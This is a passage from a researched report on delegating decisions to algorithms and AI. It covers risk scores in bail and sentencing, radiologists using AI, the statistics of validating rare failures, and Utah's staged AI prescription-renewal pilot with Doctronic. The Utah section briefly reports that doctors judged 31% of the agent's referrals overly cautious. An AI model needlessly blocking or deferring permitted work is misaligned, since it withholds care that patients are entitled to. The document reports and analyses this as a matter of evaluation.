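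Simulations like those for New York bail suggested that algorithms could greatly reduce crime or the number of people in jail. The effects were much smaller where judges kept the final decision. From 2011, for example, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

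Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore had some influence on judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

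Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The published version of the study, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

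Not all of these overrides were errors, because sentencing has several legitimate purposes and a measure of reoffending captures only one of them. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old may override the score while completely accepting its estimate of the risk. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so a bad prediction meant a bad decision. *Judging Risk* reports that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed over whether to use them at all.

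Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation, and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits another crime. Virginia's score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for this group became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

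### Pennsylvania's parole board

*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) reports a more encouraging result from Pennsylvania's parole board. The forecasts placed each prisoner in one of three groups: no new arrest, arrest for a nonviolent crime, or arrest for a violent crime. While the state was phasing in the forecasts during 2012, some were ready in time for a prisoner's hearing and others were not. At first hearings, the board paroled 58% of prisoners with a forecast and 62% of those without one.

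Berk then compared people released before and after the forecasts became widely available. Relative to no arrest, the odds of a nonviolent arrest under supervision fell by 19%, and the odds of a violent arrest fell by 34%. Given the earlier odds, that means about 30 arrests for every 100 people paroled instead of 35.

The forecasts may not have caused this fall, because they arrived gradually over six months and anything else that changed in that period, such as policing or parole supervision, could have had the same effect. The board's decisions also changed less than one would expect. Among prisoners serving time for a violent offence and confidently forecast to commit another, the board paroled 40% without the forecast and 41% with it, but among prisoners not serving time for a violent offence, the share paroled fell from 54% to 39%. Berk suggests that discussing the forecasts may have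 led board members to look more carefully at information they already had. If so, the tool helped even though the board did not simply follow it.

### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

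The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's prediction.

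The average hides two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (radiologist's own log odds)

Ideally both weights would be 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. Underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful. The model can explain why the AI sometimes did harm only if radiologists also mistakenly treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read.

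Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance of disease, and the AI then gives 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats it as a second sign of disease and, using the weights above, raises the estimate to about 59%. But the AI based its lower estimate on the same shadow, so the radiologist should probably have lowered the estimate instead.

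Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Even in the cases where the AI's prediction helped radiologists most, the AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its prediction, and looking at the prediction saved no time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its help. AI help can work, though. In AITIC, radiologists had it for every scan they read under the AI strategy, which found more cancers than standard reading. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray study had seen only 50 practice examples with the AI's output, and more training might have taught them when to trust it.

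### Two opinions instead of a review

The X-ray result fits an earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to fall short when making decisions and did better when creating something, such as a text. Combinations also worked better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI.

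This is a high standard, because a combination can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. A hospital that is not allowed to use the AI alone would care more about whether the combination does better than people alone. The experiments also predate today's AI models. If people add most when they are better than the AI, human review may have become less useful for tasks at which AI has since overtaken them.

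Later work suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how people and AI share a task. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 cases. Combining diagnoses from several people and several AI models gave more accurate results than using either people or AI models alone, because the two made different mistakes. The cases were written descriptions, so nothing a doctor might learn by examining a patient could affect the results.

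Pooling opinions is different from asking one person to check the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues used a formula to combine the AI's predictions with estimates from radiologists who had not seen those predictions. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. This is a modern example of Meehl's point that a formula can make good use of an expert's impressions. This method saves no work, however, because a radiologist still has to read every scan.

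### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can correct a tool only while they can still do the job themselves. In Leeds, doctors' own diagnoses got worse after the hospital withdrew the abdominal pain computer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raises the same worry about newer AI. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using AI to spot polyps. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

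If the fall was due to AI, doctors had come to depend on it very quickly. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients, the doctors' workload or something else at the centres over those months could also explain the fall. Its size is uncertain too, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Only 19 doctors took part, all of them experienced, so the study provides no evidence about trainees who have never worked without AI. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a time, then compare how well both groups do without it.

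The usual plan when a tool fails is to hand the work back to people, but that would also work less well if they had lost skill. A clinic could guard against skill loss by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking their results. The results would also show whether the doctors were still good enough to review the AI's work.

### Rare overrides or wide discretion

The main evidence for keeping overrides rare comes from results like those of the bail study, in which most judges were less accurate when they overrode the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat chose no better than chance. People are also often confident in bad overrides, so telling them to override only when they are sure may not help much.

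Defenders of discretion can point to the 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm and to the radiologists who made good use of a clinical history. Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. Some facts, such as Meehl's broken leg, will always be too rare for a tool to include. People may also notice a sudden change in conditions before anyone can retrain the tool, as human underwriters possibly did during COVID-19.

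Rare overrides make the most sense when the decision has a single measurable goal, the tool has recently been validated on local cases, and the reviewer has little information that the tool lacks. The bail decisions came close to meeting these conditions. The case for discretion is stronger when the reviewer can learn something relevant and checkable, when the law gives the decision purposes that the tool doesn't account for, or when conditions have changed since the last validation. If the same useful fact keeps coming up, such as a defendant's mental illness, the tool's developers should try adding it to the tool.

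Many agencies will want to allow overrides but limit them, as Michigan does by requiring its parole board to justify them in writing. Written reasons would also let an agency check later which kinds of override turned out well. This is harder for overrides that keep someone in jail, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. Such overrides were roughly half of all overrides in the bail study.

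An agency could also give more discretion to reviewers with good records. The bail judges' performance was fairly consistent. A judge who seemed one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge had done.

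## How much a record of correct decisions can prove

About 600 cases per bail judge were too few to measure any one judge's performance reliably. A tool's record has the same weakness, which matters most when errors are rare, because a tool can then work for a long time before it makes one. A tool that has handled 1,000 cases without an error may have a true error rate close to zero, or it may have been lucky.

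### The rule of three

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting all *n* cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is known as the rule of three. A tool with an error rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of making *n* decisions without an error.

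| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single error among 1,000 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule of three to bound the rate of side effects that did not appear in trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses it to set the number of test runs. A few hundred runs without damage in each condition are enough to put the upper bound on the chance of damage below 1%.

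The rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, that somebody would have noticed any error, and that the tester chose *n* in advance. Suppose a developer wants 300 correct decisions in a row and restarts the count after every error. A system that errs in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper bound on the chance that the next case will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing when the results look good enough. In a trial on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of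 a new kind of failure was below 10%.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence when the failure being tested for is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that never gives a harmful answer in a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Someone who initially thought the model's true rate of harmful answers was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 should now put the chance of the higher rate at only about 7%. If the two possibilities were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chance of the higher rate would still be about 44%.

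Testers can learn faster by looking for failures. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team can make an unsafe model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and the model doesn't misbehave, the result favors the safe model as strongly as about 4,400 clean prompts favor a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. But the team has to know both percentages, which is difficult with a new system.

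### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For some failures, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

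They then consider someone who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would need to have seen a billion already. That would take one computer about 114,000 years, or 1,000 computers 114 years.

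Other evidence can justify more confidence, but it has to be very strong. If the requirement is an even chance of a million clean hours and the test lasts 1,000, the testers must more or less have believed in the million hours before they started. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the usual reasons for such a belief are good enough:

- A developer's past success covers too few products. After eight successes in eight attempts, the estimated chance of a ninth is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%.
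- A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the real world.
- Repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the total testing time rose from 22 times the average time between failures to 70 times as repairs continued.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to rebuild at least part of the record after every change.

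Faster computers have since made long simulated tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and argued that this makes doubts about the simulation's trustworthiness more important. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the amount of evidence one can collect varies from system to system.

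A fairly small record is enough to measure the ordinary accuracy of a bail or credit score. If a score is wrong in about 16% of cases, 1,000 cases are enough to measure its error rate to within about two percentage points. Such a record is less useful for estimating the risk of rare, serious failures, or for predicting how the score will perform on cases unlike those in the record.

### How unfamiliar cases reverse a ranking

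Suppose a tool errs on 2% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while an expert errs on 5% and 8%. If a share *u* of all cases is unfamiliar, their overall error rates are

tool: 2(1 − *u*) + 20*u* = 2 + 18*u*

expert: 5(1 − *u*) + 8*u* = 5 + 3*u*

The two are equal when 15*u* = 3, so the tool is better only while fewer than 20% of cases are unfamiliar.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Tool's error rate | Expert's error rate |
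|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 6.2% |

Only the mix of cases has changed; the tool and the expert are each as accurate as before on both kinds. A validation in which 5% of cases were unfamiliar would have favoured the tool by a wide margin. It would also have provided little evidence about unfamiliar cases, which matter most later. Among 1,000 cases, only 50 would be unfamiliar, and even if the tool got all 50 right, its error rate on cases like them could still be about 6% by the rule of three.

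Partial delegation can do better than either the tool or the expert alone. If 20% of cases are unfamiliar and staff send all of those to the expert, the overall error rate is 3.2%. If staff recognise only half of them, it is 4.4%, which is still lower than the tool's 5.6% when it handles every case. The benefit therefore depends on how well staff or software can recognise unfamiliar cases.

### A bound on error in a new setting

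In practice, nobody knows a tool's error rate on unfamiliar cases in advance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a tool can do when it moves from one setting to another:

*E*(new) ≤ *E*(old) + ½*d* + *λ*

- *E*(new) is the tool's error rate in the new setting.
- *E*(old) is its error rate in the setting where researchers tested it.
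- *d* measures how much the recorded facts differ between the settings. Take any two rules of the same general type as the tool, such as two scorecards that use the same facts, and find how often they disagree with each other in each setting. *d* is twice the largest change in that figure for any pair of rules.
- *λ* (lambda) is the lowest total error, adding the two settings' error rates together, that any single rule of this type could achieve.

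The proof compares the tool with the best joint rule, the one that achieves *λ*. In the old setting, the two disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates. Moving to the new setting increases their disagreement by at most ½*d*. Adding the best joint rule's own error in the new setting gives the bound.

Researchers can estimate *d* without knowing any outcomes. Roughly, they train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones using the recorded facts. If it does little better than guessing, the two groups are similar and *d* is small.

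They cannot estimate *λ* this way, because it includes an error rate in the new setting, and measuring that requires knowing the outcomes there. Suppose the application forms a lender receives look exactly the same as five years ago, so *d* is zero, but one recognisable group, 10% of applicants, used to always repay and now always defaults. Any single rule must be wrong about this group in one of the two periods, so *λ* is at least 10%. A tool that made no errors five years ago would now be wrong about a tenth of applicants, and the lender could not tell from the forms.

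Ben-David and colleagues expect the relation between facts and outcomes to differ little between settings in practice. That is reasonable for spam filters, one of their examples, because people mostly agree on what spam is. It was a bad assumption for mortgages in the 2000s, when lenders stopped investigating borrowers.

The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a calculator. When researchers estimate *d* from *m* cases in each setting, they have to add a margin for sampling error:

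4 × √((2*v* × ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m*)

The VC dimension, *v*, measures how flexible this type of rule is, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With *v* = 10, *m* = 10,000 and *δ* = 5%, the margin is about 57 percentage points, which is far too wide to support a decision. The tool's actual error could be much lower than the bound.

### What monitoring can detect, and when

The same division limits monitoring, because a lender or hospital can detect a change in the recorded facts at once but has to wait for outcomes to detect a change in how those facts relate to them.

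| Error | When it becomes visible | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Loan that defaults | Once the borrower is about 90 days behind, often a year or more after the loan | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Released prisoner who reoffends | From the first days after release, though studies often follow people for two or three years | Offences that never lead to an arrest, and how people kept in prison would have behaved |
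| Missed cancer | When symptoms appear or at a later screen, often one or two years on | Missed cancers that doctors take for new ones |

Lenders have the best information about their errors, because they record every payment and can treat a few late ones as an early warning. Parole boards may hear about a new offence sooner, but arrests could fall because police are making fewer of them, even if crime has not fallen. A missed cancer is the hardest error to detect, because the patient has been given the all-clear and nobody is looking for it.

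Rare outcomes add to the delay. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans a month, and the share that default within a year doubles from 4% to 8%. When the first month's results are complete, the lender sees about 40 defaults instead of 20, which is unlikely to be chance, but by then it has made another 6,000 loans.

A clinic that screens 2,000 women a month might normally expect 3.5 of them to have a cancer that appears within two years of a clear screen. If that number doubles to seven, the first month's results will not prove the increase, because even at the normal rate chance would produce seven or more in about one month in 15. Six months of results, with about 42 cancers instead of 21, would be convincing, but by then the clinic will have waited two and a half years and screened 60,000 women.

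An organisation can shorten the wait by checking some decisions directly. For example, radiologists could read a random sample of the scans that software has cleared. They would find some missed cancers within days, but not the ones that people also overlook.

### Why copies of a tool fail together

If three experts each err on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 2.8%. Three copies of the same tool, given the same facts, will give the same answer, so their vote still errs on 10%. Independent errors also help without a vote, because an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects may be accepted by another. If every lender uses the same tool, the others will reject the applicant too.

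*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as the loss of the benefits of having many decision-makers, drawing on a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than less consistent, independent judgments would.

Using different tools helps less than one might expect. Suppose two separately built programs each fail on 10% of hard cases and never on easy ones, and a tenth of all cases are hard. Each program then fails on 1% of all cases, and both fail together on 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%). That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were unrelated, because the hard cases are the same for both. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason backup programs add less reliability than engineers hope. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini,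 in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that diverse programs are somewhat more reliable than a single one.

AI models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

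Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none.

Some of this agreement is warranted, because some applicants are unsuitable and good judges would agree about them. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions one includes. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so random choice is a low benchmark for agreement. Experts share training and habits too, so their errors cancel only partly.

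A long record is also weaker evidence than it looks when many cases can fail for the same reason. Suppose a tool has handled 30,000 cases without error, all at three hospitals, and the main danger is that it fails completely on the equipment some hospitals use. The sample size for that danger is three, not 30,000. Even if the three hospitals were chosen at random, the calculation behind the rule of three would not rule out failure at up to 63% of hospitals.

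### Rare errors that cost a great deal

A tool can make fewer errors than an expert and still do more harm. Suppose an expert errs in 2% of cases, at a cost of $1,000 each time. A tool makes such errors in only 1% of cases, but in one case in 10,000 it makes an error that costs $1 million. The average cost per case is

expert: 0.02 × $1,000 = $20

tool: 0.01 × $1,000 + 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $110

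In a test of 1,000 cases, the tool would probably look twice as accurate as the expert, and there is about a 90% chance that the million-dollar error would not appear. Li and colleagues point out that if a failure's possible cost has no limit, no amount of sampling can establish an upper limit on the expected cost of unseen failures.

Limiting the harm from an error is often easier than proving that the error is rare enough. If the organisation caps the tool's transactions so that no error costs more than $10,000, the tool's average cost falls to $11 per case, below the expert's. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in British nuclear power. Under the guidelines, plant designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that had to be safer than that needed other protection as well.

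### Experts have seldom passed such tests either

Few experts could show 30,000 cases without an error. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to published reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gall bladder. None of the reports included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. But the highest rate of such injuries consistent with these results ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the report.

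The fair test of a tool is whether it does at least as well as the people who now do the job. If they do it badly, demanding near-perfection from the tool keeps the worse method in use. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for robotic surgery, where they think a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Showing that a tool is as good as people can also take far fewer cases than showing that it is nearly perfect. If experts err in 0.3% of cases, about 1,000 cases without an error show that the tool is probably no worse, and if they err in 5%, about 60 are enough.

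The rule of three can make a comparison unfair. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old dye caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, which is 12 times the old dye's rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns against comparing one option's pessimistic bound with another's ordinary estimate.

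Winkler and colleagues propose starting from what doctors already believe. Suppose doctors expect a new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and are 95% sure that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they should be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.11%. This method is sensible for a product much like those already in use. It is harder to defend for a new kind of tool, because the starting belief then has little evidence behind it but still largely determines the answer.

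A standard for comparing a tool with an expert also has to cover more than average accuracy on familiar cases. An expert who errs more often may still be the safer choice if the tool's errors are more severe or happen everywhere it is used at once.

The comparison can also go out of date, because experts stop producing results to compare with the tool's once it replaces them. The car lender in the randomised trial avoided this by continuing to randomly assign some applications to people. In the earlier example, sending one in 20 familiar cases to the expert would add about 1.5 errors per 1,000 cases, but the organisation would find out, once the outcomes arrived, if the expert had become the better choice.

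## Staged delegation to AI agents

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI agent help decide whether to renew a patient's prescription. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the agent gains authority if its record is good enough. This is staged delegation, in which each increase in a tool's authority depends on evidence from the previous stage. Utah has published its contract with Doctronic, which makes the agent, along with early results and details of a dispute with the state's medical board.

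### Utah's three stages

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the label of the old prescription. The agent looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in the patient's health. It can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the request to a doctor. It can renew only about 190 common drugs and may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

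The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out these stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
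| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the agreement, the first stage is measured by the number of patients across the whole system, and Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it the same way. Some accounts differ. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, for example, reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

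The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting reviews separately for each class would require at least 2,250 reviews before the agent could renew every kind of drug alone. Under the actual terms, if one patient in 50 takes a blood thinner, doctors will have checked only about five such patients by the end of the first stage.

There is also some doubt about how many decisions will be reviewed in the second stage. The signed plan requires a review of every decision, though the state can amend it in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, which would mean about 100 patients instead of 1,000.

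### The first five months

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

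Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals, and the first doctor would agree with about 655 of them. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually sided with the agent. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate to 97%, leaving about 22 of the 720 that neither doctor approved.

The 97% figure is generous because a second opinion could only raise it. The second doctor reviewed the cases the first had objected to, but not the 655 the first had approved. If the second doctor had reviewed those and also objected to 9% of them, about 59 more renewals would have been in dispute. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and may have been subject to automation bias. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

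The sample was small, so the percentages are uncertain. If the results covered 250 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on about 180 recommendations, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

### Why 99.2% and 91% are not comparable

Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The company included the study in its proposal to the state. Both of Doctronic's founders were among its authors.

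The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the fall does not show that the AI got worse. The urgent care study compared the AI's plan with a clinician's, usually for a new complaint. In the pilot, patients already had a diagnosis and a drug, and a doctor decided whether the agent had collected enough information to continue the treatment. The 91% also excludes cases that the agent passed to a doctor. With those cases included, the first doctor agreed with about 85% of the agent's decisions (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%).

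The urgent-care study also seems to have used a loose standard for agreement. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, so in at least 18% the treatment plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This can be reasonable, since two viral infections may need the same rest and fluids. But this kind of agreement provides little evidence about whether an agent will notice that a patient's kidneys can no longer tolerate a drug.

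So the 99.2% figure could not validate the agent for renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded renewal data before the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### Agreement with doctors is not a patient outcome

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal using the information the agent had gathered. If the agent fails to ask about bleeding, or a patient forgets to mention a recent hospital stay, the doctor and the agent may agree on a harmful renewal. The abdominal pain computer in Leeds had a similar weakness, because it depended on a doctor's examination.

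Doctors and the agent can also make the same mistake. Many doctors renew long-term prescriptions with little review, and an agent that copied them perfectly would do the same. An agent's decision could also differ from a doctor's because the agent had detected something the doctor missed.

The outcomes that matter include serious side effects, hospital visits and whether patients keep taking drugs they need. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to track safety, cost and whether patients got their medicine on time. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no robust evidence of benefits and left most outcome measures to later stages. Neither Doctronic nor the public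 had reported a serious safety incident by then. That is reassuring, but doctors were still approving every renewal, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do alone.

Some effects would be hard to see even in good records of the renewals. Doctors often use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then find an unrelated problem. If patients stop making those visits, the harm could appear years later as a delayed diagnosis that nobody connects with a renewal.

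### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and confirm that the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

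Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. This is the same concern as concept shift, applied to a single patient. A blood thinner that was right in January may be dangerous in July if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that doctors were reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state received monthly reports and could cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good answer to the call for an immediate halt, but the board worried mainly about renewals in the later stages that no doctor would see.

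Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted part of that argument in a memo. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but it omits lab results, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes. The office acknowledged that the missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which the pilot targets. It still decided against requiring access to patients' full medical records, because many people have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that the company note why any patients decline.

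The memo also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state later reported removing one drug from the list. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine lab tests, yet it wanted recent test results for several drugs that remained on it. The board therefore seems to have identified real gaps in the original plan.

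### More pilots before more results

About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage. By then, the state and the board had set up a joint working group, and the American College of Physicians (2026) had written to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards. The agreement lasts 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to a year.

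Utah has meanwhile approved an agent with broader powers. In September 2026, Nolla Health started a pilot in which AI can issue a patient's first prescription for an acne cream or similar treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI issues them, review those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a sample each week. As of October, two other newly approved pilots, one for prescription renewals and one for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun.

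Nolla's stages have fewer patients than Doctronic's, even though starting a drug is a bigger decision than continuing one. Lower risk partly justifies the smaller numbers, because the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and the AI can choose only from approved treatments. But Nolla's main evidence is again agreement with clinicians. Nolla reports that they accept more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

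Interest in such pilots is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's experiment. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, mention about 40 new proposals. But the state can waive only its own laws, and it is unclear whether some of these agents also need FDA approval as medical devices. In July an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

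### Levels of autonomy for general-purpose agents

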